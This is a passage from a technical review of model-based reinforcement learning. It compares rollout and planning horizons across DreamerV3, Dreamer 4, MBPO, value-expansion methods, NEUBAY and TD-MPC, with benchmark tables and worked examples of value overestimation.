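DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts in Minecraft last less than a second, while a skilled player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The value function partly makes up for the short rollouts by estimating rewards beyond their end, and the recorded episodes help by letting rollouts start partway through the task.

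A reward may come 150 steps after the agent gathers the materials for a tool. Only rollouts that start within 15 steps of the reward can contain it, so at first the critic raises its estimates only for the states just before the reward. Rollouts that start a little earlier then end in those states, which raises the value of their own starting points. After ten or more rounds, the higher value reaches the moment when the agent gathered the materials, where the reward still has 64% of its full weight. No rollout has to cover all 150 steps, because the recorded episodes supply starting points along the whole way. However, the agent must first find the reward in the real game before the model can learn to predict it.

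All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes included one. DreamerV3 reached an average return of 9.1 out of about 12. PPO, the model-free baseline with the same discount factor, reached 5.1, so the horizon set by the discount factor does not by itself explain DreamerV3's result.

Dreamer 4 is a cleaner test of training in imagination because it never practises in the game. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning inside its world model. During evaluation, it follows a fixed list of subtasks that the researchers wrote. The table shows how often agents built on the same world model obtained three of the items in 1,000 episodes.

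| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no subtasks | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Imitation, with subtasks | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Imitation with subtasks, then training in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Training in imagination raised the success rate for iron pickaxes by 12 percentage points and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is based on seven successful episodes. The list of subtasks affected the iron pickaxe results more than training in imagination did, which means that people did much of the agent's long-range planning when they wrote the list.

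The list does not cover the stretch from the iron pickaxe to the diamond in detail. Successful episodes reached the pickaxe after 13.3 minutes on average and the diamond after 20.7. These averages come from different sets of episodes, but the gap is roughly 9,000 steps. With γ = 0.997, a reward that far away has almost no weight, and even one minute away its weight is below 3%. The diamond reward can therefore have taught the agent little about the first minutes of the search. In those minutes the agent probably relied on habits learned from human players, which a penalty in the training objective stops it from abandoning.

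DreamerV3's Minecraft result shows that imagined rollouts can be much shorter than the objective horizon. Neither this result nor Dreamer 4's shows that a short-sighted agent can plan 20 minutes ahead, because DreamerV3 had intermediate rewards and Dreamer 4 had human demonstrations and a written plan.

### Tests of the imagination horizon

Few studies have directly tested the horizon in later Dreamer agents, and their results conflict. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) trained DreamerV3 to control a robot arm in simulated air hockey with horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps. Longer horizons gave higher rewards and more stable learning but needed more memory. The agent received a reward only when a player scored or when it committed a fault. At 50 decisions per second, a 10-step rollout lasts a fifth of a second, so few rollouts would include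 a goal.

Schäfer and colleagues found the opposite on the Control Suite's walker. In a side experiment for their study of imagined motion, they retrained DreamerV3 with a horizon of 64. Training was unstable throughout, and reward reached about 400, compared with about 955 for the published agent, which used a horizon of 15. They don't claim that poor predictions caused the drop, and one task isn't enough to show how horizon affects performance in general.

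*Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison. It modifies DreamerV3 to start rollouts from invented states instead of recorded ones, and tests horizons of 5, 10 and 15 on 20 Control Suite tasks. The averages below are calculated from the paper's per-task results. The average number of steps covers only the 19 tasks on which all three versions reached 90% of DreamerV3's best score.

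| Horizon | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final return | 843 | 855 | 865 |
| Environment steps to 90% of DreamerV3's best score | 411,000 | 420,000 | 335,000 |
| Final return on Finger Spin | 582 | 802 | 878 |

Cutting the horizon from 15 steps to 5 lowered the average final return by 2.5%, and more than two thirds of that loss came from Finger Spin. The shortest horizon beat the longest on eight tasks, including Acrobot. Learning speed fell more than final return did, with the agent needing about 23% more experience to reach the same standard.

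These figures need some caution. The averages printed in the paper are lower (801, 821 and 831) and don't match its per-task scores, although they rank the three horizons in the same order. The paper also lists a standard deviation of zero for most tasks, which is implausible for five training runs. The modified agent also has extra value functions with their own horizon, so it isn't clear that the imagination horizon was the setting that changed.

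The air hockey result is consistent with one from a different kind of agent. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 50 steps worked best. Its tasks give a reward only for success, and the paper suggests that longer rollouts are more likely to reach success. The walker, by contrast, earns a reward at every step, so even a short rollout contains useful feedback. Longer rollouts may therefore help mainly when rewards are rare, as long as the model stays accurate enough.

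### Why the length matters in both directions

In the original Dreamer, long rollouts can make the gradients unusable. The effect of the first action on a reward n steps later is a product of n factors, one per model step. If each factor is 1.1, the product is about 4 after 15 steps and about 450 after 64. If each is 0.9, the product after 64 steps is about 0.001, so the actor learns almost nothing from that reward. DreamerV3's Reinforce method avoids this problem, so exploding gradients could explain the unstable walker only if Schäfer and colleagues used an implementation that sends gradients through the model.

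In every version of Dreamer, imagined trajectories can drift away from real experience, and the actor learns from all the states in a rollout, including the last ones. An imagined state is on average about 8 steps from a real one in a 15-step rollout and more than 32 steps in a 64-step rollout, so the actor does much of its training in situations that the model may have got wrong. The actor can also learn to seek out errors that raise the predicted reward, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls model exploitation. Errors such as the walker model's failure to respond to a slippery floor would do more damage in longer rollouts.

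Very short rollouts depend on the critic to tell good actions from bad ones. Two different motor commands leave a robot in almost the same position after one step, so a small error in the critic's estimates can make the worse command score higher. After 15 steps, the robot may be falling in one rollout and still upright in the other, and the difference is much easier to detect.

Short rollouts also spread information about rewards more slowly. The agent relies heavily on the critic with either 5 or 15 steps, but information about a distant reward takes about three times as many rounds of updates to reach an early state with 5-step rollouts as with 15-step ones. That would slow learning without necessarily lowering the final score, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues found. The effect should be strongest early in training, because DreamerV3's critic initially predicts a value of zero for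 every state, which makes the agent as short-sighted as the 2019 version without a value function.

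## Choosing the length of synthetic rollouts for training

Dreamer's policy learns from imagined trajectories. Other agents keep a standard model-free algorithm and use the model to generate extra training data or improve the value function's training targets. As in Dreamer, a value function normally estimates the reward beyond the end of each rollout. Researchers usually keep these rollouts to a few steps, a habit later papers tend to trace to a 2019 study of MBPO. More recent work with fixed data sets has found that some agents need rollouts of several hundred steps.

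### MBPO's branched rollouts

Some earlier agents started every rollout at the beginning of an episode, so the model had to predict 500 steps to produce any data about step 500. Some papers got around this by shortening the benchmark tasks. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead introduces MBPO, which starts each rollout from a random state in its store of real experience. The current policy chooses the actions and the model predicts the next k steps. Even one-step rollouts can then cover every part of an episode that the agent has reached.

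Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, trains on the synthetic steps as if they were real. MBPO generates 400 rollouts for every real step, which gives SAC enough data for 20 to 40 updates per real step. Model-free algorithms usually become unstable with that many updates. Each training target is one predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so a 15-step rollout supplies 15 training examples. Changing the rollout length therefore changes which states SAC trains on, but not the number of predicted rewards in each target.

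MBPO learned much faster than SAC alone. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that SAC reached after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC with as many updates as MBPO but no model learned only slightly faster than standard SAC, so most of MBPO's gain there came from the synthetic data.

### The bound behind short rollouts

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below the return that the branched rollouts predict. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the current policy and the policy that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's one-step error on the states that the current policy visits. Both are total variation distances. After collecting terms, the bound for k-step rollouts with rewards of at most r_max is

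gap ≤ 2·r_max · [γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m/(1−γ)]

The left-hand term is the error from using states that an older policy visited. It shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the current policy chooses the actions in them. The right-hand term is the model's error, which grows with every step. Going from k to k+1 steps lowers the bound as long as γ^k·ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if the model's error is 10% smaller than the policy difference, and 69 steps if it is half the policy difference.

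The model's error under the current policy is unknown until the agent collects new data, so the first version of the bound assumes that it equals the error on the recorded data plus 2ε_π. This sum is always greater than ε_π, so this version favours k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error grows as the policy moves away from the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data, so a well-trained model can be accurate enough to justify some rollout steps.

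The bound is too loose to set the length precisely. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.01 and ε_m = 0.005, the bound allows a gap of about 169 times the largest reward even at the rollout length that minimizes it, although the return can't exceed 100 times that reward.

### MBPO's schedules and ablation

Janner and colleagues chose the rollout length for each task. They used one-step rollouts throughout training on three tasks, and on the other three they started with one step and lengthened the rollouts as the model improved.

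| Task | Rollout length | Period of growth, in real steps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Inverted Pendulum, Walker2d | 1 | none |
| Hopper | 1 to 15 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Ant | 1 to 25 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Humanoid | 1 to 25 | 20,000 to 300,000 |

In tests of fixed lengths on Hopper, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of the full schedule. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was still accurate enough for them to be usable, and with 500 steps the agent couldn't learn effectively. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) reports a similar pattern for agents that learn to adapt to new tasks. One-step branched rollouts mostly worked best, and they did much better than rollouts generated entirely by the model.

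The Hopper result is good evidence that one step can be enough, but weaker evidence that long rollouts are harmful in general. It comes from one task, and a fixed 200-step rollout continues even after its predictions have gone wrong. The agent also kept collecting real data, which corrects overestimated action values, while an agent that learns from a fixed data set has no such correction.

### Value expansion with a perfect model

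Value expansion adds H-step returns from model rollouts to a model-free algorithm. Critic expansion uses these returns in the critic's target, in place of the estimated value of the next state. Actor expansion uses them to improve the policy by sending gradients back through the rollout. The original Dreamer does both.

If compounding error were the main limit on these methods, a perfect model should make long rollouts much more useful. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator. They added value expansion to SAC on five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running, with rollouts of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps and nine seeds for each setting.

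Performance peaked with rollouts of five steps or fewer, both with the simulator and with the learned model. Each added step brought a smaller improvement than the last, and rollouts longer than five steps sometimes lowered the return. In an extended version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), critic expansion with the simulator raised the final score by at most about 20% compared with SAC without rollouts. No other combination improved the final score noticeably. On four simplified Atari games, rollouts of up to ten steps in the simulator didn't help.

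Compounding error can't explain a plateau that also appears with a perfect model, so Palenicek and colleagues looked for other causes. Longer rollouts made the critic's targets much noisier, but the plateau remained when they averaged 30 rollouts per target or used a policy with no randomness. Changing the discount factor made no difference either, although they tested this only on the pendulum.

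Actor expansion often failed completely at long horizons because the gradients through the rollout exploded. On HalfCheetah this happened from three steps onwards with the simulator, but only from 20 steps with the learned model. A more accurate model can therefore make actor expansion harder. One possible reason is that forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and a neural network smooths out the change.

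Critic expansion doesn't send gradients through the rollout, so its results need a different explanation. Most likely, the critic had little error left to remove. Its average target was almost the same at every rollout length, which suggests that it already estimated returns well. Extra model steps can't much improve an estimate that's nearly right, even when the steps are free of error.

Real data can supply much of the same benefit as synthetic rollouts. Retrace, a model-free method, builds multi-step targets from recorded trajectories and corrects for changes in the policy since they were recorded. It performed about as well as critic expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster than five-step critic expansion.

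These results don't apply to methods such as MBPO that use rollouts as training data. Palenicek and colleagues left these methods out because they clearly benefit from a perfect model, which would let an agent generate unlimited data as good as real experience.

### Different lengths for data and gradients

Even with an accurate model, the critic can limit how many steps are useful. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-step Plan Value Estimation*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a critic to estimate the value of following a plan of several actions from a real state. The policy update then needs the critic's estimate only at the real state, instead of at a series of predicted states that may be wrong. Three-step plans worked better than plans of 1, 5 or 10 steps. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning the values of longer plans. Each extra step adds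 an action to the critic's input, much as it enlarges a planner's search, and a better world model would not make the values easier to learn.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses two rollout lengths. A 20-step rollout generates states that the current policy would probably visit. From those states, the agent runs separate five-step rollouts to calculate the critic's targets and the policy's gradient. The 20-step rollouts can be long because no gradient passes through them.

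They tested the two parts on ten control tasks with eight seeds. The full agent learned faster than versions that dropped either the 20-step rollouts for generating states or the five-step rollouts for targets and gradients. They also varied each length while holding the other fixed. For generating states, they tried 0, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and a fairly long rollout such as 20 was better than none. For targets and gradients, they tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps. Very short rollouts slowed learning and very long ones made the gradients explode, so five was a good compromise.

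Another test shows why the longer rollouts help. Kubo and colleagues froze a trained policy and model, then trained new critics with and without states from the 20-step rollouts. Critics trained with those states had lower errors, especially early in training. Early accuracy matters because the policy keeps changing, and each update depends on the critic's current estimates.

The experiments also show that short rollouts can require more computation. Without the five-step rollouts, the double-horizon agent works much like MBPO, and it did notably worse on every task with only one update per real step. More updates improved its performance but took longer. MACURA, a version of MBPO that adapts its rollout length to the model's uncertainty, makes 20 updates per real step on Humanoid. MACURA took 33 to 104 hours to complete 500,000 real steps, depending on the task, while the double-horizon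 agent took 3 to 5 hours and learned at least as much from the same amount of data.

### Long rollouts from fixed data sets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed data set and can't try anything out, so errors in the value function are more dangerous. If the critic overrates an action that isn't in the data, the policy learns to prefer it, and the agent gets no new experience that could correct the mistake. Most offline methods therefore penalise uncertain actions, and model-based ones usually keep their rollouts short as well.

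In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed the penalties and found that short rollouts then failed. Their agent, NEUBAY, treats the data as evidence about many possible environments and is trained to maximize its average return across them. Its policy takes the whole episode so far as input, so it can adapt to how the real environment behaves.

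The argument for long rollouts in NEUBAY starts from the H-step return, which ends in a value from the critic. The predicted rewards may be fairly accurate if the model generalises well, but the final value is more likely to be too high. NEUBAY updates its critic one step at a time, but these updates chain together along the rollout, so an error in the final value carries back to the start with weight γ^H. This weight shrinks as rollouts get longer.

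With short rollouts, the same error can also build up over repeated updates. Suppose the model is perfect, but each use of the final value adds an overestimate of 1 to whatever overestimate e the critic already has. The critic's error then settles where e = γ^H·(e + 1), which gives e = γ^H/(1−γ^H). For γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Rollout length | 1 | 5 | 15 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
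| Weight of the final value | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Overestimate after many updates | 99 | 19 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

A real model adds its own errors, so the benefit lasts only while the predicted rewards remain reliable. Ni and colleagues made several changes to keep them reliable for longer.

The agent starts its rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does, but stops each one according to the model's uncertainty instead of after a set number of steps. It trains 100 models and measures how much their predictions disagree. The rollout ends once they disagree more than they do on any step in the data set. If they never do, it can continue to the end of the episode. Earlier methods also stopped rollouts when uncertainty was high, but they usually capped the length as well.

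NEUBAY uses 100 models because a small set may agree by chance on a wrong prediction. MBPO uses seven and picks one at random for every step. NEUBAY keeps the same model for a whole rollout, so each rollout follows a single guess about the environment. On 12 locomotion data sets from D4RL, the average score was 80.1 with 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a neural network to a standard size, limits how fast errors can grow in a rollout. NEUBAY's models predict the change from one state to the next, so normalising the layer before the output caps that change. Over H steps, the predicted state can move by at most H times the cap, which rules out exponential growth. The prediction can still be wrong, but it can't reach impossible values within a few steps. In a test on HalfCheetah data, the predicted states grew out of control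 after about ten steps without normalisation and stayed within bounds with it.

With these changes, rollouts became very long. On 21 of the 23 data sets with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. Ni and colleagues then lowered the stopping threshold, which shortens the rollouts. At the strictest setting, a rollout stops when the models disagree more than they do on 90% of recorded steps. The table gives average scores. The last two rows leave out tasks where the agent scored zero.

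| Stop above this share of recorded disagreement | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At the 90% setting, the score fell to 5 or less on 16 data sets. In these cases, the critic's estimates were far higher than the returns the agent earned, as expected from the argument. The exception was the maze tasks, where shorter rollouts lowered the average by only about ten points.

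### How far the NEUBAY result goes

The comparison is somewhat unfair to short rollouts. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set with the longest rollouts, then kept those settings when they shortened them. Retuning might have recovered part of the loss. Their agent also had no penalty for uncertainty, whereas MOPO, a well-known offline method, penalises uncertain predictions and typically uses rollouts of one to five steps. Long rollouts can also work with a penalty, as MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps with a very large penalty for entering uncertain regions.

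NEUBAY's overall scores were competitive but not the highest. It achieved the best average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, and three of those gains were statistically significant, but the best competing model-based method had a higher average on each of the four benchmarks. The difference was small on D4RL locomotion (83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1) and large in the mazes (64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8).

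NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on how well the data covered the environment. It was among the best methods on five of seven data sets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and on five of eleven with low-quality behaviour. With medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only three of fifteen. On one of those fifteen, which contains data from a single moderately skilled hopping policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the score to 105.8. Data from only one way of behaving give the models little evidence about anything else, and long rollouts can't supply that evidence.

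### Longer rollouts for robot policies

Longer rollouts worked better in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, a robot-policy study from November 2026, partly for a different reason. A large pretrained model proposes 50 actions, and a small policy learns to correct them five at a time inside a world model. Each prediction covers five environment steps, so the rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps that the study compared contain only two, five and ten model steps, all fewer than Dreamer's usual 15.

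The method also adds no value estimate at the end of a rollout, so the last step's target is just its immediate reward, which is zero until the task succeeds. If a rollout stops just before success, its last step gets a target of zero, and this happens more often when rollouts are short. The critic can still learn the state's value from rollouts that start later, since these can pass through the same state and go on to succeed. The agent makes this easier by starting most rollouts near the end of the task at first, then moving the starting points back. Repeating the comparison with a value estimate at the end of each rollout would show how much of the benefit comes from length itself.

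Training the model better also helped. On a set of long robot-arm tasks, the pretrained policy succeeded 52.0% of the time. Training the policy in a model that had learned only one-step prediction raised this to 61.4%, and using a model that had also been trained on its own predictions raised it to 71.2%. All these figures are for the longest rollouts, which suggests that a designer who wants longer rollouts should train the model for them.

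### A rule for choosing the length

A designer can start by checking whether the model or the value function is less accurate, using real trajectories from the current policy that neither was trained on. From states along these trajectories, the designer estimates the return with rollouts of 0, 1, 5, 20 and more steps, each ending in the value function, and compares the estimates with the actual returns. If the error falls as rollouts get longer, the value function is less accurate and more model steps are worthwhile. If the error rises, the model is less accurate. Unlike the earlier error threshold, which only gives a bound, this check is a direct measurement.

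The right starting point also depends on what the rollouts are for and whether the agent can collect more data.

| Situation | Length to try first | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| New data available, rollouts used as training data | 1 step, growing to 15–25 | Lengthen only as the model improves |
| New data available, rollouts used for the critic's targets | 1–5 steps | Lengthen if the critic is still inaccurate |
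| Gradients pass through the model | About 5 steps | Shorten if the gradients explode |
| Fixed data, moderate or broad coverage, no penalties | Until the models disagree | Add a penalty if estimated values far exceed returns |
| Fixed data, narrow coverage | 1–5 steps, with a penalty for uncertainty | Lengthen if the models agree well beyond that |

The advice on gradients has the strongest support, because two research groups saw long rollouts cause exploding gradients. The advice on critic targets comes from tasks where the critic was already accurate, so it may not hold when rewards are rare. For training data, the length ablation in the MBPO paper covers only Hopper, while Kubo and colleagues got good results with 20 steps from the start. It's unclear whether NEUBAY's 100 models and layer normalisation would make much longer rollouts useful to an agent that can still collect data.

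The advice for fixed data is the least certain. It comes mostly from one agent, and Ni and colleagues sorted the data sets into broad groups, so the level of coverage at which long rollouts stop helping hasn't been measured. The accuracy check is also weaker here, because recorded trajectories come from older policies and can't be used to detect when the critic overrates an action those policies never took. NEUBAY's settings came from trying candidates in the real environment, which a designer with only a fixed data set may be unable to do.

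## TD-MPC: planning a few steps with a learned value estimate

TD-MPC uses its model to choose each action, as PlaNet does, whereas Dreamer and MBPO use theirs to train a policy. Unlike PlaNet, TD-MPC adds to each plan a learned estimate of the reward that would come after the plan ends. It plans five steps ahead, and its successor, TD-MPC2, plans three.

### One decision, step by step

According to *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, TD-MPC chooses an action as follows:

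1. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, which for most tasks is a list of 50 numbers.
2. The planner draws 512 sequences of five actions from normal distributions and adds about 25 sequences proposed by a learned policy.
3. The model predicts the rewards and latent states that each sequence would produce. The score is the sum of the five discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state.
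4. The planner keeps the best 64 sequences and refits the distributions to them. Better sequences count for more, so two extra points of score multiply a sequence's weight by about 2.7.
5. After six rounds of sampling, scoring and refitting, the agent draws the first action from the final distribution, executes it and plans again from the new observation.

TD-MPC starts each search from its previous plan, moved forward by one step, whereas PlaNet starts from scratch. The learned policy also chooses the action at the end of each plan, because the value function estimates the return of a state-action pair. The policy supplies the next action in the value function's training targets as well, since running the planner for every target would take too long.

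TD-MPC2 works in much the same way. With three-step plans and six rounds, it predicts fewer than 10,000 steps per decision, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. In the Control Suite, it repeats each action twice, so a plan covers only six environment steps.

Hansen and colleagues set TD-MPC2's discount factor according to episode length. They use 0.99 in the Control Suite, where an episode has 500 decisions, and 0.95 in benchmarks with 100 decisions per episode. If rewards are constant, the lower discount factor reduces the terminal value's share of a three-step plan's score from 97% to 86%.

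### A terminal value that reverses the ranking

Suppose a robot earns up to 1 point per step for running fast, and γ is 0.99. Plan A is to lunge forward, which earns many points immediately but leaves the robot tipping over. Plan B is to regain balance first.

| | Plan A: lunge | Plan B: regain balance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Discounted sum of rewards | 2.67 | 1.78 |
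| Value of the last state | 20 | 60 |
| The same value, discounted by three steps | 19.41 | 58.22 |
| Total score | 22.08 | 60.00 |

A planner that counts only the rewards picks A, and the robot falls. If the planner also counts the terminal value, it picks B, even though the fall would happen after both plans have ended.

The planner relies heavily on the value function. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predicted rewards of two three-step plans can differ by at most 2.97. State values can be as high as 100, so an error of 3.1 in the value of a plan's last state, about 3% of the scale, can outweigh any difference in predicted reward.

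### Starting with one-step plans

TD-MPC's gradual increase from one step to five takes 25,000 decisions, or about 50 episodes for a robot that repeats each action twice.

The value function is as unreliable as the model at this stage. The final layers of the reward and value networks start at zero, so a new agent predicts zero reward everywhere. A short plan at least limits how many bad predictions build on one another. The paper doesn't report training without this schedule, and the settings for TD-MPC2 list a constant horizon of three, so it's unclear how much the gradual increase matters.

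### What happens with less planning

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* tests trained agents on five Control Suite tasks, varying either the horizon or the number of search rounds. Each result averages five runs. On Quadruped Walk, which has a four-legged robot with 12 motor commands, more planning generally increased the return, but the agent still performed adequately with half the usual planning computation when it used fewer rounds. On Quadruped Run, cutting the horizon from five steps to one did not significantly reduce the return and shortened planning time from about 20 to 12 milliseconds.

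The amount of planning made little difference on tasks with simple dynamics, such as Cartpole Swingup Sparse. Across all five tasks, which also included Fish Swim and Reacher Hard, the paper describes five steps and six rounds as a good balance between return and computation.

The agent can also skip planning and act from its learned policy. This was nearly six times as fast but generally earned less reward, especially on the two quadruped tasks. Planning therefore helped on Quadruped Run, although the length of the planning horizon hardly mattered. Most of the benefit there probably came from searching for a better next action than the policy's, rather than from looking further ahead.

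These agents had trained with five-step plans, so an agent trained with one-step plans from the start might do worse.

Hansen and colleagues do not report how TD-MPC2 performs at different planning horizons. They compared the planner with the policy alone on Dog Run, Humanoid Walk and a task in which a robot arm picks up any of 74 objects, as well as in an agent trained on 80 tasks, but they give the results only as charts. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) later published numerical results in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, testing TD-MPC2 on 103 tasks with three seeds each. The table gives average return for the Control Suite and success rates for the other benchmarks. Meta-World and ManiSkill2 are sets of robot manipulation tasks, and MyoSuite simulates a hand moved by muscles.

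| | Control Suite | Meta-World | MyoSuite | ManiSkill2 | Time per step, Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 512 candidates | 820 | 84% | 40% | 65% | 27.3 ms |
| Planner, 64 candidates | 639 | 85% | 24% | 63% | 26.9 ms |
| Learned policy alone | 560 | 82% | 18% | 48% | 1.9 ms |

Removing the planner lowered the return by 32% in the Control Suite and more than halved the success rate in MyoSuite, but it hardly affected performance in Meta-World. The ManiSkill2 figures are uncertain by more than 50 percentage points either way because the benchmark has so few tasks.

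Cutting the candidates from 512 to 64 reduced the return in the Control Suite by 22% and saved almost no time, probably because the hardware evaluates candidates in parallel. TD-MPC2 normally refits its distributions to the best 64 candidates. If Goh and colleagues left that setting unchanged, the smaller search kept all 64 candidates and could only give the bad ones less weight, which would exaggerate the loss.

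The agent doesn't need to plan at every step, however. Goh and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the planner and alternated between the two. Planning at every second step gave a return of 813 in the Control Suite, almost as high as planning at every step, while planning at every tenth gave 699. Another version planned mainly in unfamiliar states and scored 823 in less than half the usual time.

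### Longer plans and variable depth

There is little direct evidence on how TD-MPC2 performs with longer plans. *HaM-World* ran TD-MPC2 with a planning horizon of five steps instead of three, but compared different horizons only for its own planner. In Mondal and colleagues' experiments, the original TD-MPC became unstable when they trained it with a horizon of 20.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change in lighting or background can make the encoder of a camera-based agent produce an unfamiliar latent state, and how the error then compounds with every step of the rollout. This could make longer plans riskier. VIGOR, which builds on TD-MPC2, trains the model to make the same predictions from heavily altered images as from lightly altered ones.

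On six Control Suite tasks with visual changes not seen in training, VIGOR had an average return of 778 and TD-MPC2 had 599. This comparison doesn't vary the horizon, so it doesn't show whether shorter plans would also have helped.

A planner can also combine return estimates from several depths. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses several learned dynamics models and estimates the return after each step of a rollout. It averages these estimates over all models and depths, so an error at one depth has less influence on the choice of action. On 35 tasks from the Control Suite and a humanoid-robot benchmark, the agent learned faster than the best earlier methods on the harder groups of tasks and matched them on the easy group.

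For future work, Evers proposes that the planner choose its depth along with its actions, according to how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the models' estimates for one plan average 50, 52 and 55 at depths of 1, 3 and 10 steps, with standard deviations of 6, 2 and 10. A planner that picked the highest average would choose ten steps, perhaps only because of an error. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 44, 50 and 45, so the planner would choose three. The thesis illustrates the method on only one state of Reacher Hard, so it doesn't show whether the method would increase the return.

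### Where the foresight comes from

Results on Finger Spin suggest that a value function can make up for a shorter planning horizon. In the PlaNet paper, planning 12 steps ahead with a perfect simulator and no terminal value scored 825. TD-MPC scored 943 from camera images after 100,000 environment steps, using a learned model and five-step plans. Both repeated each action twice, so TD-MPC's plans covered 10 environment steps and the simulator planner's covered 24. The two planners also search differently, so the terminal value may not explain the whole gap. But the simulator baseline in the TD-MPC paper, which also lacked a terminal value, failed on tasks with sparse rewards even though it planned twice as far ahead as TD-MPC.

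TD-MPC can do well with plans of only a few steps when its value function is good, because that function estimates the rewards that come after the plan ends. The agent's objective still covers about 100 decisions.

### How the planner hides errors in the value function

This arrangement needs an accurate value function, but planning can prevent the agent from correcting the value function's errors. The value function estimates the return of the learned policy, while the planner chooses the actions that the agent tries and records. If the value function overrates an action, the policy learns to prefer it. The planner may reject the same action because the model predicts low rewards over the next few steps. The agent then never tries the action, so it never collects the data that would lower the estimate. A model-free agent following its policy would try the action, receive a low reward and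 lower the estimate.

The overestimate can still do harm because training targets use the policy's preferred action, which spreads the error to earlier states. The planner then becomes more likely to choose plans that end in those states.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the problem by comparing TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return of its policy, run without the planner, over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high on Hopper Stand, which has four motor commands, and 231% too high on Dog Trot. On sliding and running tasks with a humanoid robot that has 61 motor commands, they were 746% and 2,159% too high. The full agent's returns were probably closer to the estimates, because the policy alone tends to do worse on complex tasks.

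Lin and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the planner's return can exceed the policy's. One term multiplies the gap from the previous round of learning by (1+γ^H)/(1−γ^H). With γ = 0.99, this factor is 66 for three-step plans and 20 for ten-step plans. The bound is very loose, because returns have a maximum and so the gap can't keep growing at that rate. But the factor is above 1 at every horizon, so a longer plan doesn't guarantee that the gap will shrink.

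Longer plans don't reduce the weight of the terminal value much either. The weight is still 0.90 at ten steps, so most of an overestimate reaches the plan's score. Improving the value function addresses the overestimate more directly.

### Repairs to the value function

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated value while keeping some randomness. Lin and colleagues modified this training to also reward the policy for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose. The training targets then depend more on actions for which the agent has data.

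The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks, but the average gain on seven difficult Control Suite tasks was small. A version whose policy only imitated the planner, without trying to maximise estimated value, did almost as well on Dog Trot and humanoid running. Avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to matter more on these tasks than improving the policy directly.

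Another approach is to penalise plans whose value estimates are uncertain. Hansen and colleagues tried this with a TD-MPC2 agent trained on fixed data from 80 tasks, measuring uncertainty by how much its value functions disagreed. A moderate penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times as large lowered it to 44.1.

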